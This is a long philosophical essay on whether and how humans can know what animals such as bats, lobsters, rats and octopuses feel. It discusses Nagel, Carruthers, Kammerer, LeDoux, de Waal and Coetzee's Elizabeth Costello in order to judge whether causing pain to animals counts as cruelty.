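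A blind man who finds his way by clicking could still help with the noisy room. He presumably knows what happens when a lorry drives past and he loses the echoes, so he could tell a sighted keeper about one thing the ultrasound might do to her bat. Neither of them would then know whether noise also makes a bat's echoes unpleasant in some way particular to bats.

Schwitzgebel and Gordon argue in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* (2000) that sighted people echolocate too, usually without noticing. If that is true, Nagel was wrong to say that bat sonar works like no sense we have. Yet they agree with him that most people know very little about what echolocating is like, and they take this as evidence that people can be badly mistaken about their own experience. This should worry anyone who makes imagination the test of what we can know about animals. People would fail that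 test for one of their own senses, and nobody thinks this stops them from knowing when another person is in pain.

### Describing experience without sharing it

At the end of the 1974 paper, Nagel says that we can currently think about the subjective character of experience only by using imagination to take up the subject's point of view. He suggests that philosophers try to develop an "objective phenomenology". It would describe what experiences are like in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. Philosophers might begin by trying to explain seeing to someone blind from birth. He thinks comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would be useless. He has more hope for describing the structure of perception, though he expects that something would always be left out.

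In *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's "Challenge" to Physicalism*, Tümkaya takes this proposal to be the real aim of Nagel's project, which was to include consciousness in an objective, scientific account of the world. Nagel's later remarks fit that reading. In the 2024 preface, he denies that he put consciousness beyond scientific understanding altogether and argues that science should expand to include it. In *Animal Sentience*, he writes that the discoveries by Griffin and others about bats' experiences are precisely the kind of result he had envisioned.

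Some inferences about animal experience are ordinary. If an animal's eyes don't respond to infrared light, it doesn't see infrared, and if it can tell red from green, it probably experiences them differently. Allen-Hermanson considers these inferences sound but so uncontroversial that they hardly need philosophical defense.

The philosopher Andrew Lee has developed a more precise version of the proposal. He calls a fact objective if understanding it does not depend on which kinds of experience a subject can have. Facts about how red looks are not objective in this sense, because only a subject capable of something like colour vision can understand them. But Lee argues that purely structural facts about experience are objective. These facts concern how experiences relate to each other, such as how many ways they can vary or which are more alike, and leave out what each is like in itself.

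Lee's main example is human colour experience. It varies in hue, saturation and brightness, so we can model it as a three-dimensional space in which similar colours lie close together. Someone who had never seen colour could understand the geometry of that space. If we learned that the same geometry fitted a bat's echo experiences, we would have learned something about what they are like. Lee argues that a person needs only two things to understand a fact like this, and can have both without having sonar. One is the general concept of an experience, which any conscious creature has the experience to form. The other is a set of structural concepts, such as part, number and distance, which also apply to things that aren't experiences.

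Lee does not claim this would show that an animal is conscious. For example, we might learn from physical facts about a lobster that its nervous system sorts smells along six dimensions without learning whether it experiences any smells. We would have to establish separately that the sorting is an experience before we could use its structure to describe what the experience is like.

A description of structure may also fail to distinguish pleasure from pain, which is a serious limitation for judging cruelty. Imagine that an animal's pleasures and pains each range from 0 to 10 in strength. A pleasure of 2 is then as far from a pleasure of 5 as a pain of 2 is from a pain of 5. If the two scales match in every such respect, a description that gives only distances fits both equally well, and nobody could tell from it whether the animal was enjoying itself or suffering. Real pleasures and pains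 may not match so neatly, but structure alone may still leave out what a person needs to know about the bat in the noisy room, which is whether the echoes feel bad.

To describe that, she has to use a concept with some feeling in it. Lee discusses the suggestion that the more general a fact about the quality of an experience is, the more kinds of creature can understand it. He thinks this is plausible as long as structure is set aside. Perhaps only bats could grasp the fact that an echo sounds unpleasant in exactly the way it does to a bat. But anyone who has ever found anything unpleasant can understand the far more general fact that the echo is unpleasant.

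## Applying human words such as pain and fear to other creatures

A child learns the word "pain" when she falls over and an adult says it must hurt. She goes on learning it almost entirely from people, through her own toothaches and grazed knees and through others' complaints. A guest who says the lobster in the pot is in pain applies this word to an animal with no voice, no facial expressions and a nerve cord along its belly instead of its back. Her charge of cruelty fails unless the word, or one close to it, is true of the lobster. Nagel applied "pain" to bats, as part of a schematic conception of their experience, without much defence. The guest might be reasoning from her own case, responding to how the lobster behaves, or relying on the ancestry it shares with her.

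### Reasoning from one's own case

In 1865 John Stuart Mill asked how he knew that the people he saw walking and talking had minds. His answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, is the classic argument from analogy. Other people have bodies like his, and he knows from his own case that feelings depend on having such a body. They also show the outward signs that feelings cause in him, so they probably have feelings too. The same reasoning seems to extend to a dog, which has a brain and nerves and yelps when someone steps on its paw.

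Mill had observed only one mind, his own. John Dupré, whom Benham quotes, complained that generalising from one case to a population of billions hardly deserves to be called an argument. A. J. Ayer replied that each of us has observed pain and its outward signs together many times, in many situations. But all those observations are of the same person, so they still amount to one case.

Alec Hyslop gave a better reply. If the state of my body causes my pain, and like causes have like effects, then a body in the same state as mine will produce pain too. One well-understood case can be enough to support this inference. The reply works well for other people, whose bodies are very like mine. Whether it works for a lobster depends on which features of my body produce the pain, and I can't discover that by attending to how the pain feels.

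Allen (2004), in *Animal Pain*, makes this the main objection to using analogy for animals. For every similarity between humans and another species, a critic can point to a difference, and without a theory of how bodies produce pain nobody can say which of them matters. Gary Varner had tried to be systematic in 1998. He compared seven groups of animals on six points:

- whether they have nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli
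- whether they have a central nervous system
- whether the two are connected
- whether the body makes its own opioids
- whether painkillers change the animal's responses
- whether it responds to injury as humans do

Only mammals clearly had all six features in Varner's table. Varner tentatively drew the line between vertebrates and invertebrates, though he thought some simpler vertebrates might not feel pain. Allen pointed out that some entries were already out of date. For example, the table listed amphibians as lacking nociceptors, but researchers had found them in frogs. Even a correct table would not show how much each feature should count.

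Some similarities between humans and other animals, such as nociception (the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli) and learning to avoid harm, are clearly weak evidence that the animals feel pain. *Minding Mammals* (Shriver, 2006) notes that people with a severed spinal cord still have nociception below the injury but report that it doesn't hurt. A cockroach can learn to hold its legs clear of an electrified solution even without a head.

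Reasoning from the human case can go wrong even with animals that almost everyone agrees feel pain. According to a policy Allen quotes, the United States Department of Agriculture classed a procedure as painful if one would reasonably expect it to cause a human more than slight or momentary pain or distress. By that standard, playing a very loud ultrasonic tone to a dog would not count as painful, because a person would hear nothing. Making a kangaroo rat walk across a floor heated to 45°C would count as painful, though an animal adapted to the desert may not mind it. The word "pain" can apply to both a dog and a person even though different things hurt them.

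Many philosophers now prefer to argue that minds are the best explanation of what others do. Robert Pargetter compared believing in other people's minds to believing in electrons, which nobody sees but which explain what we do see. He thought this reasoning could also work for species that feel and behave differently from us. But a lobster's thrashing can reasonably be explained as a reflex, whereas the rival explanations for people's behavior are far-fetched, such as that God controls everyone else.

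### The stone and the wriggling fly

Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected Mill's assumption that a person can know what pain is from his own case and then ask whether anyone else has it. In section 293 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might all contain different things, yet people could go on using the word. So if "pain" were the name of something each person finds only in herself, that private thing would have nothing to do with what the word means in conversation. People can teach the word and correct each other's use of it because pain shows in what they do.

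In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imaginary critic asks whether Wittgenstein's view implies that there is no pain without pain behaviour. Wittgenstein answers in section 281 that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. He then asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and says one might as well ascribe them to a number. But when we look at a wriggling fly, he writes, the difficulty vanishes and "pain seems able to get a foothold here".

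On this view, the guest who sees the lobster thrash is responding to the kind of behaviour with which people learned to use the word "pain", not noting a resemblance and then inferring a hidden cause. Wittgenstein describes pity as one form of being convinced that someone else is in pain. The philosopher John Searle similarly says that he treats his dog as a conscious being without inferring that it is one. Allen objects that this begs the question against anyone who seriously wonders which animals are conscious.

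Wittgenstein explains better than Mill why it makes sense to ask whether a fly is in pain but not whether a stone is. This doesn't show that the fly is in pain, though, since a headless cockroach also wriggles. Someone who follows Wittgenstein can reply that behaviour counts towards pain without guaranteeing it, as when an actor writhes on a stage, and that a missing head is a good reason to withdraw the word. But for a whole lobster, we still have to study lobsters to find reasons to keep the word or withdraw it. Resemblance to human behaviour is also a matter of degree, and an animal that suffers without moving much shows very little of the behaviour that would lead us to use the word.

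Hacker (2002), in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, applies Wittgenstein's approach to Nagel's phrase "there is something it is like". If you ask a woman what it was like to hear again after years of deafness, she may say that it was wonderful, but not that it was *like* wonderful. Hacker therefore thinks that "there is something it is like for her to hear" confuses a comparison with a question about her attitude. He also thinks that "What is it like for a bat to be a bat?" lacks a contrast. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, because men are soldiers too and she might have been something else. But no other creature could be a bat, and a bat could not have been anything else. At most, then, the question is about what a bat's life is like, and anyone who knows enough about bats can answer it.

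Nagel could give up the phrase and keep most of his point, since he never meant it as a comparison. Hacker also claims that most experiences have no feel at all. He says that seeing a lamp post differs from seeing a postbox only because the objects differ, and that normally neither sight evokes any reaction. This seems hasty, because a person blind from birth lacks something that a sighted person has, even when the sighted person is bored by lamp posts. But Hacker makes an exception for pain, which he considers disagreeable by definition, so the guest still needs to ask whether the lobster finds the boiling water disagreeable.

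### Shared ancestry

A bat's wing and a human arm have the same basic arrangement of bones because bats and humans inherited it from a common ancestor. Biologists call such an inherited likeness a homology. If bats and humans also inherited the mechanisms of pain, the word "pain" applies to both for much the same reason that "forelimb" does. Homology explains why two bodies are alike, which provides some of the theory that the argument from analogy lacked.

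Marchesini (2025), in *Feeling Like a Bat*, uses homology to defend claims about animal feelings against the charge of anthropomorphism. He argues that people who attribute a homologous feeling to an animal are not projecting, because humans and the animal inherited it from a common ancestor. He also argues that the perceived worlds of different species overlap, and that closely related species share more. He accuses Nagel of treating each species' point of view as closed off from the others, which is unfair because Nagel placed the distance between minds on a continuum.

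Body parts inherited from a common ancestor can come to serve different functions. Two of the small bones that carry sound through our middle ear, for example, were jaw bones in our distant ancestors. So even when an animal has the same brain region as we do, researchers still have to find out whether it does the same job. In humans, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal part of the brain, helps make pain unpleasant. All mammals have this region, and Shriver cites evidence that it plays a similar role in other mammals. Birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish don't have it, but he thinks it would be premature to conclude that they have nothing that serves the same function.

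Octopuses and insects are a much harder case. Their ancestors and ours separated more than half a billion years ago, when the last common ancestor had at most a very simple brain, and complex brains evolved separately on each side. The traits we share with them are very old and basic. Leeches and sea snails have nociceptors, for example, and Varner found firm evidence of natural opioids in insects and earthworms. But traits like these can be present without any feeling, just as nociception continues below a severed spinal cord.

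Separate lineages can evolve the same solution, which biologists call convergence. An octopus's eye, with its lens and retina, evolved independently of ours, but we call it an eye because it does the same job. "Feather" refers to a particular structure, so an insect's wing covering would not be a feather however well it kept the insect warm. If "pain" is like "eye" and means any state in which a creature feels bad about an injury and wants it to stop, an octopus could be in pain even though its brain evolved almost entirely separately from ours. If "pain" is like "feather" and requires a particular kind of brain tissue, an octopus would also need to have evolved that kind of tissue.

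Marchesini accepts convergence as a second way to justify such claims, since similar surroundings shape different animals in similar ways. It is a weaker justification than homology, because natural selection favours animals that protect their injuries but could produce that behaviour by more than one mechanism, perhaps only some of which involve feeling. Shared ancestry gives good support for calling a bat's state "pain" but little for an octopus's. Support for octopus pain has to come almost entirely from how the animal behaves and what its nervous system does, and biologists have proposed behavioural criteria for that purpose.

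### Feeling a pain and minding it

Some patients on morphine report that they still feel their pain but no longer mind it as much. In 1978 Dennett pointed out that these reports conflict with two things most people believe about pain: that it is an experience we mind, and that anyone who thinks she is in pain is in pain. Together these beliefs imply that a patient who thinks she is in pain must be having an experience she minds, which some of these patients deny.

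Scientists have suggested addressing this problem by separating the sensory side of pain, which is its location, quality and strength, from the affective side, which is its unpleasantness, or valence. Shriver reports that patients with a surgically destroyed anterior cingulate cortex gave much the same account as the morphine patients. He also describes the opposite case, a patient with damage to the sensory areas of the cortex who had a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between the fingertips and the shoulder but could not describe its quality, location or strength at all.

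Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to separate the unpleasantness of pain from its strength in healthy people. The subjects put their hands in moderately painful water at 47°C. When the experimenters suggested that the water was more unpleasant, the subjects rated it as more unpleasant but rated the sensation as no stronger. When the experimenters suggested that the sensation was stronger, both ratings went up. In brain scans, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the unpleasantness, while activity in a sensory area followed the strength of the sensation.

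Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case of pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, in 1928. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* quotes their report that the patient reacted hardly or not at all when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects, and that she never tried to avoid the investigator. Six later patients could feel normally but did not withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body or react to threatening gestures, and they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about thirty reported cases and notes that all six patients could still recognise the stimulus as painful.

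Philosophers disagree about what people with pain asymbolia have lost. Nikola Grahek thought that they had pain without painfulness. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies, which would explain why threats don't bother them. On his view, the pain may be intact while the patient's relation to it has broken down. Others, as in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, deny that the state is pain at all, and Hacker's definition would commit him to agreeing.

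We can judge cruelty without settling that dispute. If the lobster in the pot were like Schilder and Stengel's patient, it might feel strong heat in a particular part of its body and not mind at all. Someone could still blame the cook for killing it, but he would not have made it suffer, whether or not philosophers agreed to call its sensation "pain". If it were instead like the patient with the damaged sensory areas, it could suffer badly without being able to tell where the heat was. The charge of cruelty therefore depends on the affective side of the experience. So does the question of proportion, because Rainville's subjects found the water more unpleasant without feeling a stronger sensation.

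Experiments on rats suggest that other mammals also have both sides of pain. Perry Fuchs and his colleagues made one of each rat's paws oversensitive by tying off a nerve, then put the rats in a chamber that was half dark and half light. Rats normally prefer the dark, but the researchers shocked the sensitive paw in the dark half and gave equally strong shocks to the other paw in the light half. The rats began spending much more time in the light. After the researchers destroyed the anterior cingulate cortex, the rats spent about as much time in the light as they had before the nerve injury, but they still jerked their paws away from the shocks.

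A flinch alone is poor evidence of suffering, because a rat can still flinch after the brain region that seems to make it mind pain is destroyed. This weakens the evidence from the oxen in *Ford v. Wiley*, which flinched at a light touch. In another experiment, monkeys could hold down a button for food while a device heated their skin, or release it and lose the food. After damage to an area that feeds into the affective pathway, they stopped releasing the button to escape the heat, but in a separate task they could still signal when the temperature dropped from a harmful to a harmless level.

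Shriver interprets both experiments as showing that the animals felt pain without minding it. The rats may instead have lost the ability to learn which half of the chamber to avoid. Other researchers found that exciting the anterior cingulate cortex made rats avoid a place where nothing had hurt them, and that blocking it prevented them from learning to avoid a place where something had. They described this brain region as producing a teaching signal. In people, such a signal goes with an unpleasant feeling, and the similarities that rat and human brains inherited from a common ancestor are a reason to expect the same in rats. But even a spinal cord disconnected from the brain can learn to avoid harmful stimuli, so the simplest kind of learning can't prove that an animal feels anything.

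The anatomical division is less clear than Shriver's account suggests. Allen cites a review by Robert Coghill, who found that the early studies of brain surgery patients had assessed pain only minimally. In later, more careful studies, patients who had prefrontal surgery complained less of pain but tolerated sudden painful stimuli less well than before. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who still felt the emotional side of pain despite damage to three brain regions that scientists associate with it, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. It adds that no study has replicated the original finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula.

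People can still report a difference between feeling a pain and minding it, and these results don't undermine that distinction. But they make looking for one part of the brain a riskier way to decide whether an animal can suffer. A mammal with an anterior cingulate cortex might not use it quite as we do. If a human can find pain unpleasant with that region badly damaged, its absence in a fish or an octopus is weak evidence that the animal can't.

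### Whether a threatened animal feels fear

Scientists disagree even more sharply about the word "fear". Most people would say that a rat is afraid when it freezes at the smell of a cat. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that humans and other mammals inherited a defensive survival circuit, which detects threats and triggers protective behaviour and changes in the body. The ability to detect and respond to danger may be older than nervous systems, and perhaps as old as life. He does not think that we inherited a fear circuit, and he regards fear as a conscious feeling that cognitive circuits in the cortex produce.

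LeDoux used to write of a "fear system" in the brain, but according to *Understanding Emotions* he now calls this a mistake. The term made it easy to assume that whatever makes a rat freeze also makes a person feel frightened. *The ecology of human fear* gives his replacement, "threat-induced defensive reactions", which describes what the rat does without claiming that it feels afraid.

In *The Four Realms of Existence*, LeDoux says that a person feels fear only when she uses what she has learned and remembered to interpret her situation as dangerous to herself. A reviewer of the book concludes that, on this account, animals and infants cannot feel fear, because feeling it requires having the word. The reviewer also notes that LeDoux accepts that a person can feel aroused, uncomfortable or distressed without labeling the feeling as fear.

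The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists worried too much about anthropomorphism and too little about the opposite mistake, which he called "anthropodenial". This is the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. His main argument was that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that similar mental processes produce the behaviour than that each species evolved its own. A scientist who says that a child is afraid, but that a chimpanzee behaving the same way in the same situation merely shows a defensive reaction, needs to justify the difference.

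LeDoux agrees that humans share the defensive circuit with other mammals, but denies that this circuit produces the feeling of fear, even in humans. If he is right, de Waal's argument from simplicity shows that the child and the chimpanzee share the reaction, but not that they share the feeling. According to *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held instead that homologous systems deep in the brain produce both the defensive behaviour and the felt fear, in rats and humans alike.

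The best evidence on this disagreement would come from people, because they can say what they feel. LeDoux's position would gain support if people regularly reacted defensively to threats while reporting no fear, and if drugs that calmed frightened rats left patients feeling as anxious as before. It would gain more if reports of fear depended on parts of the cortex that other mammals lack. De Waal's would gain support if stimulating the circuits we share with other mammals made people feel afraid, and if damaging those circuits took the feeling away while damage to the newer parts of the cortex did not. A woman who lost her language after a stroke and later recovered it could also say whether she had felt afraid while she had no language. If she had, fear doesn't require having the word at the time, although LeDoux could reply that she had kept the concept.

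None of these results would settle the matter for lobsters or octopuses. De Waal's argument is strongest for apes and weaker for animals less closely related to us. A state can feel bad without being fear in LeDoux's sense, so his restriction on the word matters less to a charge of cruelty than it first appears to. Suppose a bat gets into a house and beats against a closed window. Someone watching may be wrong to call it afraid, if fear requires a bat to think of itself as in danger. The bat could still be in a state of arousal that it finds horrible, and "distressed" would then be a good word for it.

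## Whether moral concern depends on imagining what is felt

Someone who pities a bat beating against a window normally assumes that the bat feels something. If it feels nothing, her pity seems misplaced. The philosopher Peter Carruthers once accepted this conclusion for almost every animal. Ten years later, he thought it could make sense to pity the bat even if it felt nothing.

### Carruthers's case against pity

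In *Brute Experience*, Carruthers (1989) began with experiences that people have without being aware of them, such as blindsight. In another of his examples, a man driving along a familiar road, absorbed in holiday plans, steers round a double-parked lorry. He must have seen it, but he isn't aware of seeing it and can't remember it afterwards. Carruthers inferred that an experience can guide what someone does without being like anything for that person. He therefore thought Nagel was wrong to say that a creature has experiences only if there is something it is like to be that creature.

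He argued that an experience is conscious only if the creature can think about it, in thoughts that it can think about in turn. He took it as uncontroversial that dogs, sheep, pigs and chickens can't do this. So he concluded that they experience everything, including their injuries, the way the driver experienced the lorry.

To work out when pain calls for sympathy, Carruthers imagined a woman called Mary who is never conscious of any pain in her legs. When somebody jabs pins into her feet, she grimaces, groans and tries to make them stop, and a severe injury makes her scream. But she sincerely says that she feels nothing. Suppose a doctor who knows about her condition finds her after an accident with badly injured legs, screaming louder than anyone else. Carruthers thought the doctor should treat the others first, unless she was bleeding badly, because they were suffering and she was not.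 He believed that animals are always in Mary's position. He concluded that their pains have no rational claim on our sympathy, that nobody can blame people for being indifferent to factory-farmed animals, and that it is wrong to spend money on relieving animals' pain when the money could help humans.

The example of the driver supports this theory less than it seems to, because he may have seen the lorry consciously and forgotten it at once. The theory also implies that babies are not conscious of their pains. Carruthers accepted this, and said we should go on comforting babies because of the effect on the people they will become. People have good reason to reject the theory if they are surer that a screaming baby feels pain than that consciousness requires thinking about one's own thoughts.

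### Imagining a cat

In *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), Carruthers still held that animals, except possibly the great apes, have no conscious experiences. He now relied on a higher-order thought theory, according to which a mental state feels like something only if it is available to thoughts about that state. He did little to defend the theory here because he wanted to know what would follow for sympathy if it were true.

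Most people are convinced that there is something it is like to be a cat. Carruthers suggested that this conviction may come from their habit of imagining the world from a cat's point of view to work out what is in its mind. They always imagine conscious experiences, because nobody knows how to imagine a perception that isn't like anything. They would imagine the same thing whether or not the cat was conscious, so what they imagine is no evidence that it is.

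This warning doesn't depend on the higher-order theory. Someone who imagines being a stone rolling downhill may imagine getting dizzy, and nobody concludes that stones get dizzy. But the warning gives no reason to think that cats are not conscious. A cat's mammalian brain and the way it guards an injured paw are still evidence that it is conscious, whatever anyone imagines.

### Harm as thwarted desire

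Carruthers assumed that moral values come from human attitudes or human reasoning, and he expected sympathy to have a central place in them. He therefore couldn't treat pain as bad in itself, independent of what anyone thinks or feels about it. If it were, an animal's pain might be bad whether or not it felt like anything. He also assumed that things are in a creature's interests only through their effects on its mind. Even good health, he argued, may not be in the interests of a man whose country conscripts healthy people to fight a bloody and unjust war. So he had to find out what makes a state of mind bad for the creature in it, and appealing to an animal's interests would not avoid that question.

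Carruthers started with masochists. Some people put up with pain for the sake of what comes with it, as a patient does when having a boil lanced. A "pure" masochist welcomes certain pains for their own sake, and would not wish the sensation away even if everything else could stay the same. Carruthers thought such people probably exist, but he needed only for them to be possible. The pure masochist has the same sensation as anyone else but is not harmed by it. Carruthers concluded that pain harms the rest of us because we want not to have it, and that the most basic kind of psychological harm is having a desire thwarted. He thought the case of patients on morphine who still feel their pain but no longer mind it supported the same conclusion.

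The example of the masochist may not prove this much. Someone who thinks that feelings are what matter can reply that the masochist has the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness, and that unpleasantness is also something people feel. That unpleasantness, rather than a thwarted desire, would then be what harms the rest of us. Carruthers admitted in a note that he had not strictly ruled out a related view, on which the harm consists of the sensation and the thwarted desire together. He preferred his own account because it was simpler. He also thought that thwarting a desire unrelated to sensation, such as the desire for a university degree, can harm a person by itself.

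Carruthers thought that a frustrated desire harms someone only if the frustration is subjective. He imagined a woman who leaves Earth forever on a rocket with no radio, after paying for a statue of her late husband in a city square. Some months later, lightning destroys the statue. She badly wanted the city to honour her husband, but she will never know what happened, and he thought it would be inappropriate for a stranger to feel sorry for her. He said much the same about a husband who dies happy without finding out about his wife's affair.

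Carruthers argued that a creature is frustrated if it registers that it hasn't got what it wants. It doesn't have to *feel* frustrated; if it did, his theory of consciousness would rule out animals again. A hungry animal wants to eat and is aware that it isn't eating. It is frustrated if the desire and the awareness are active together when it is working out what to do. It need not know that it has the desire, just as it can be surprised without knowing that it expected something else. By this test, a lobster is frustrated if it wants to get out of the pot and registers that it is still in there. A reflex flick of the tail would not be enough, because a reflex doesn't require a desire.

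Carruthers invented a man called Phenumb to show that moral concern for someone doesn't depend on his feeling frustrated. Phenumb can see, hear and feel pain like anyone else, and he knows what he wants. But he feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no disappointment when he fails. When he fails, he just believes that something he values has not come about. If Phenumb struggles to finish a project and begs for help, it seems right to help him, and if he fails, it seems right to be sorry for him even though he doesn't feel disappointed.

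If the higher-order theory is true, an animal differs from Phenumb in having no beliefs about its desires and no preferences about which desires to have. Carruthers argued that neither difference matters. The bad thing for Phenumb is that he knows he has not reached his goal, and it seems irrelevant that he also knows it was his goal. As for preferences, we can feel sorry for a smoker who craves a cigarette while trying to quit, even though she wants the craving to go unsatisfied. Carruthers concluded that sympathy for an animal's frustrations can be appropriate too.

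He also explained why he no longer trusted cases like Mary's. Conscious people tend to regard only their conscious desires as their own. They have to discover their unconscious desires as an outsider would, by interpreting their own behaviour. So when such a person says her injured leg doesn't bother her, she is in no better position than anyone else to judge whether the unconscious frustration harms her.

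### Whether an unfelt frustration can make an act cruel

If a lobster wants to get out of boiling water, registers that it can't, and feels nothing, Carruthers would say that the cook still harms it. In *Suffering without Subjectivity*, a sequel from 2004, he argued that a creature without phenomenal consciousness can even suffer. If he is right, a guest who accuses the cook of cruelty *to the lobster* could be correct that there is a victim, even if the lobster feels nothing.

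Phenumb is a poor test of this claim because he is a conscious man who can tell people what matters to him. We may feel sorry for him because he is conscious in other ways, even though he doesn't feel this failure. A better test would take away all his experiences and leave something that still pursues goals, fails and reports that it has failed. Many people's sympathy would probably fade. Carruthers could reply that it fades only because they can't imagine an unfelt frustration, and that they are mistaking a limit of their imagination for a fact about harm. He may be right, but this only answers an objection and gives no positive reason to think that the unfelt frustration is bad for anyone.

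Veit and Browning (2023), in *Defending Sentientism*, describe the rival position as the view that a creature must be capable of good or bad feelings to have moral status, or matter for its own sake. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, defends the weaker claim that at least some felt states matter in themselves, and supports it by comparing cases. Lasting damage aside, an invasive operation is less bad for a patient under anaesthetic. Torturing animals would be much less bad if they felt no pain. It is bad if a conscious but completely paralysed patient feels unhappy, but nobody has the same worry about a patient in a coma.

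These comparisons don't clearly separate feeling from wanting. A patient under anaesthetic feels nothing, but she presumably isn't trying to get away from the surgeon either, and a patient in a coma presumably has no active desires. Carruthers could therefore agree with Dung about both patients. Mary's case does separate the two, because she tries hard to make people stop jabbing her feet but says she feels nothing. In 1989, Carruthers thought it was clear that she was not suffering. In 1999, he thought what she said could not settle whether she was harmed. Someone who still accepts his earlier view can call the cook callous, but not cruel to a lobster that feels nothing.

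The guest's accusation also goes beyond what Carruthers set out to prove in the 1999 paper. He argued that an animal's frustrations are a *possible* object of sympathy. He left it to moral theory to decide whether anyone is obliged to sympathise with them, and his own answer was a heavily qualified no. Even if the cook did cause harm, the guest still has to show that it was wrong to do so.

### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

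Carruthers argued that animals could matter even if they had no feelings. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that feeling probably doesn't have the special moral importance people attach to it, even in humans. He uses "sentience" for the capacity to have any phenomenally conscious states, not only pleasant or unpleasant ones. He assumes that the mind is entirely physical and that introspection misleads us by making our experiences seem like something more. If so, phenomenal consciousness either doesn't exist, a view called strong illusionism, or is quite different from how it seems.

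If phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, it can't be what makes a creature matter, but creatures may still suffer. *Defending Sentientism* points out that illusionists such as Dennett don't deny that suffering exists, only that it is what most philosophers take it to be.

Kammerer thinks that even if phenomenal consciousness exists, there may be no fact about whether many animals have it. Suppose human consciousness is a process in which one part of the brain makes information available to many others. A lobster's nervous system might do something that only partly resembles this. If consciousness is just the physical process, scientists have no further ingredient to look for, and someone would have to decide whether to call the lobster's process "consciousness". Kammerer thinks a creature's moral status can't depend on an arbitrary decision about how to use a word.

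Kammerer also questions how we know that pain is bad. Most people think they can be certain of it by attending to their own pain. He argues that if introspection misleads them about what pain is, they should be less confident that it is right about pain's badness. This weakens a common reason for caring about animals, that we know how bad our own pain is and infer that theirs must be bad too.

Kammerer suggests that ethics could be based on desires instead of sentience. An animal's pain would then be bad because the animal wants it to stop, sometimes very intensely. He thinks we can define a desire by what it does, so there is in principle a fact about whether an animal has one, and scientists can investigate it from outside. He doesn't want to replace sentience with another sharp line between creatures that matter and those that don't. He expects desires to vary in many ways, from the crude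 valuing that some researchers ascribe even to bacteria up to the human ability to care about something and want to go on caring about it. The more sophisticated kinds would count for more.

Dung replies that physicalists don't have to accept so much indeterminacy. Our ordinary beliefs about consciousness could help fix what the word refers to, just as our beliefs about a clear, odourless liquid help fix what "water" refers to. Most animals would then be clearly conscious or clearly not. Some borderline cases would remain, but there are also borderline cases of having a preference or a moral obligation. If a person ought to give ten dollars a month to charity but not a million, there is no exact amount at which the obligation ends.

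Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, argues that our ordinary beliefs about consciousness are too inconsistent to rely on. Many people find it obvious that a nation whose members were organised to work like a brain would not itself be conscious, which suggests that consciousness requires brain tissue. Many also find it obvious that they would stay conscious if silicon parts doing the same job gradually replaced their neurons, which suggests that it doesn't.

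Dung and Kammerer also disagree about how much introspection can tell us. Dung points out that people are reliable when they notice that they are in pain. He adds that someone can judge "this is really bad" without assuming anything about whether the pain is physical, so being wrong about that does not undermine her judgement. Kammerer thinks the judgement still loses much of its authority, because people had taken it to be beyond doubt. He likens them to a reader who believes every word of the Bible is infallible and then finds a mistake. That reader has to change her mind much more than someone who only expected the Bible to contain some historical truth. He leaves open how much confidence in the badness of pain should remain.

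This seems enough for the guest in the kitchen to object to the cook. She doesn't need to be infallible about the badness of pain, and few people who want to boil lobsters argue that agony is harmless. Kammerer's alternative is also open to a version of his own objection. We may believe that thwarted desires matter partly because we know how it feels to be hungry or trapped. If that feeling can't justify the belief, he needs another reason why it is bad for a creature not to get what it wants.

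### Elizabeth Costello's answer to Nagel

Carruthers and Kammerer both try to make moral concern independent of how we imagine an animal feels. Elizabeth Costello, the main character of J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals* (1999), makes that imagining central. She is a novelist who lectures at an American college on how people treat animals. She thinks Nagel, in writing about bats, makes too much of the difference between a bat's mind and ours. She says that to be a living bat is to be full of being, just as to be fully human is. She calls this experience joy and thinks it is hard to sustain in confinement.

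Costello wrote a novel about Marion Bloom, Leopold Bloom's wife in James Joyce's *Ulysses*. She tells her audience that "there are no bounds to the sympathetic imagination," and argues that if she can think her way into the existence of someone who never existed, she can do the same with a bat, a chimpanzee or an oyster, because they are alive, as she is.

Peter Singer's response in the same book, itself a piece of fiction, includes the objection that imagining a person who doesn't exist isn't hard, because a novelist can base her on people she knows, but that this doesn't help with a bat. Costello also can't be wrong about Marion Bloom, except about what Joyce wrote. If she imagines that Marion is bored on a certain afternoon, then Marion is bored in her novel, but she may be mistaken if she imagines that a caged bat is bored.

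Costello disagrees with Nagel less than she supposes. She claims that bats feel the joy of being alive in a body, not that she knows how an echo seems to them. This joy is a very general type of experience, and Nagel thinks we can ascribe such types to animals as part of a schematic conception of their experience. He would ask for her evidence that bats feel joy, and even more for her evidence about oysters.

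Costello is more persuasive about a chimpanzee. In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tested whether a chimpanzee called Sultan would stack crates to get bananas hung out of his reach. In Costello's retelling, Sultan wonders what he has done wrong and why the man no longer likes him, but the man will reward him only for working out how to use the crates. Costello can't know that Sultan had these thoughts, but her story makes a listener notice that the experiment could reveal only one kind of thinking. A scientist could go on to study how chimpanzees react when a familiar keeper suddenly withholds food.

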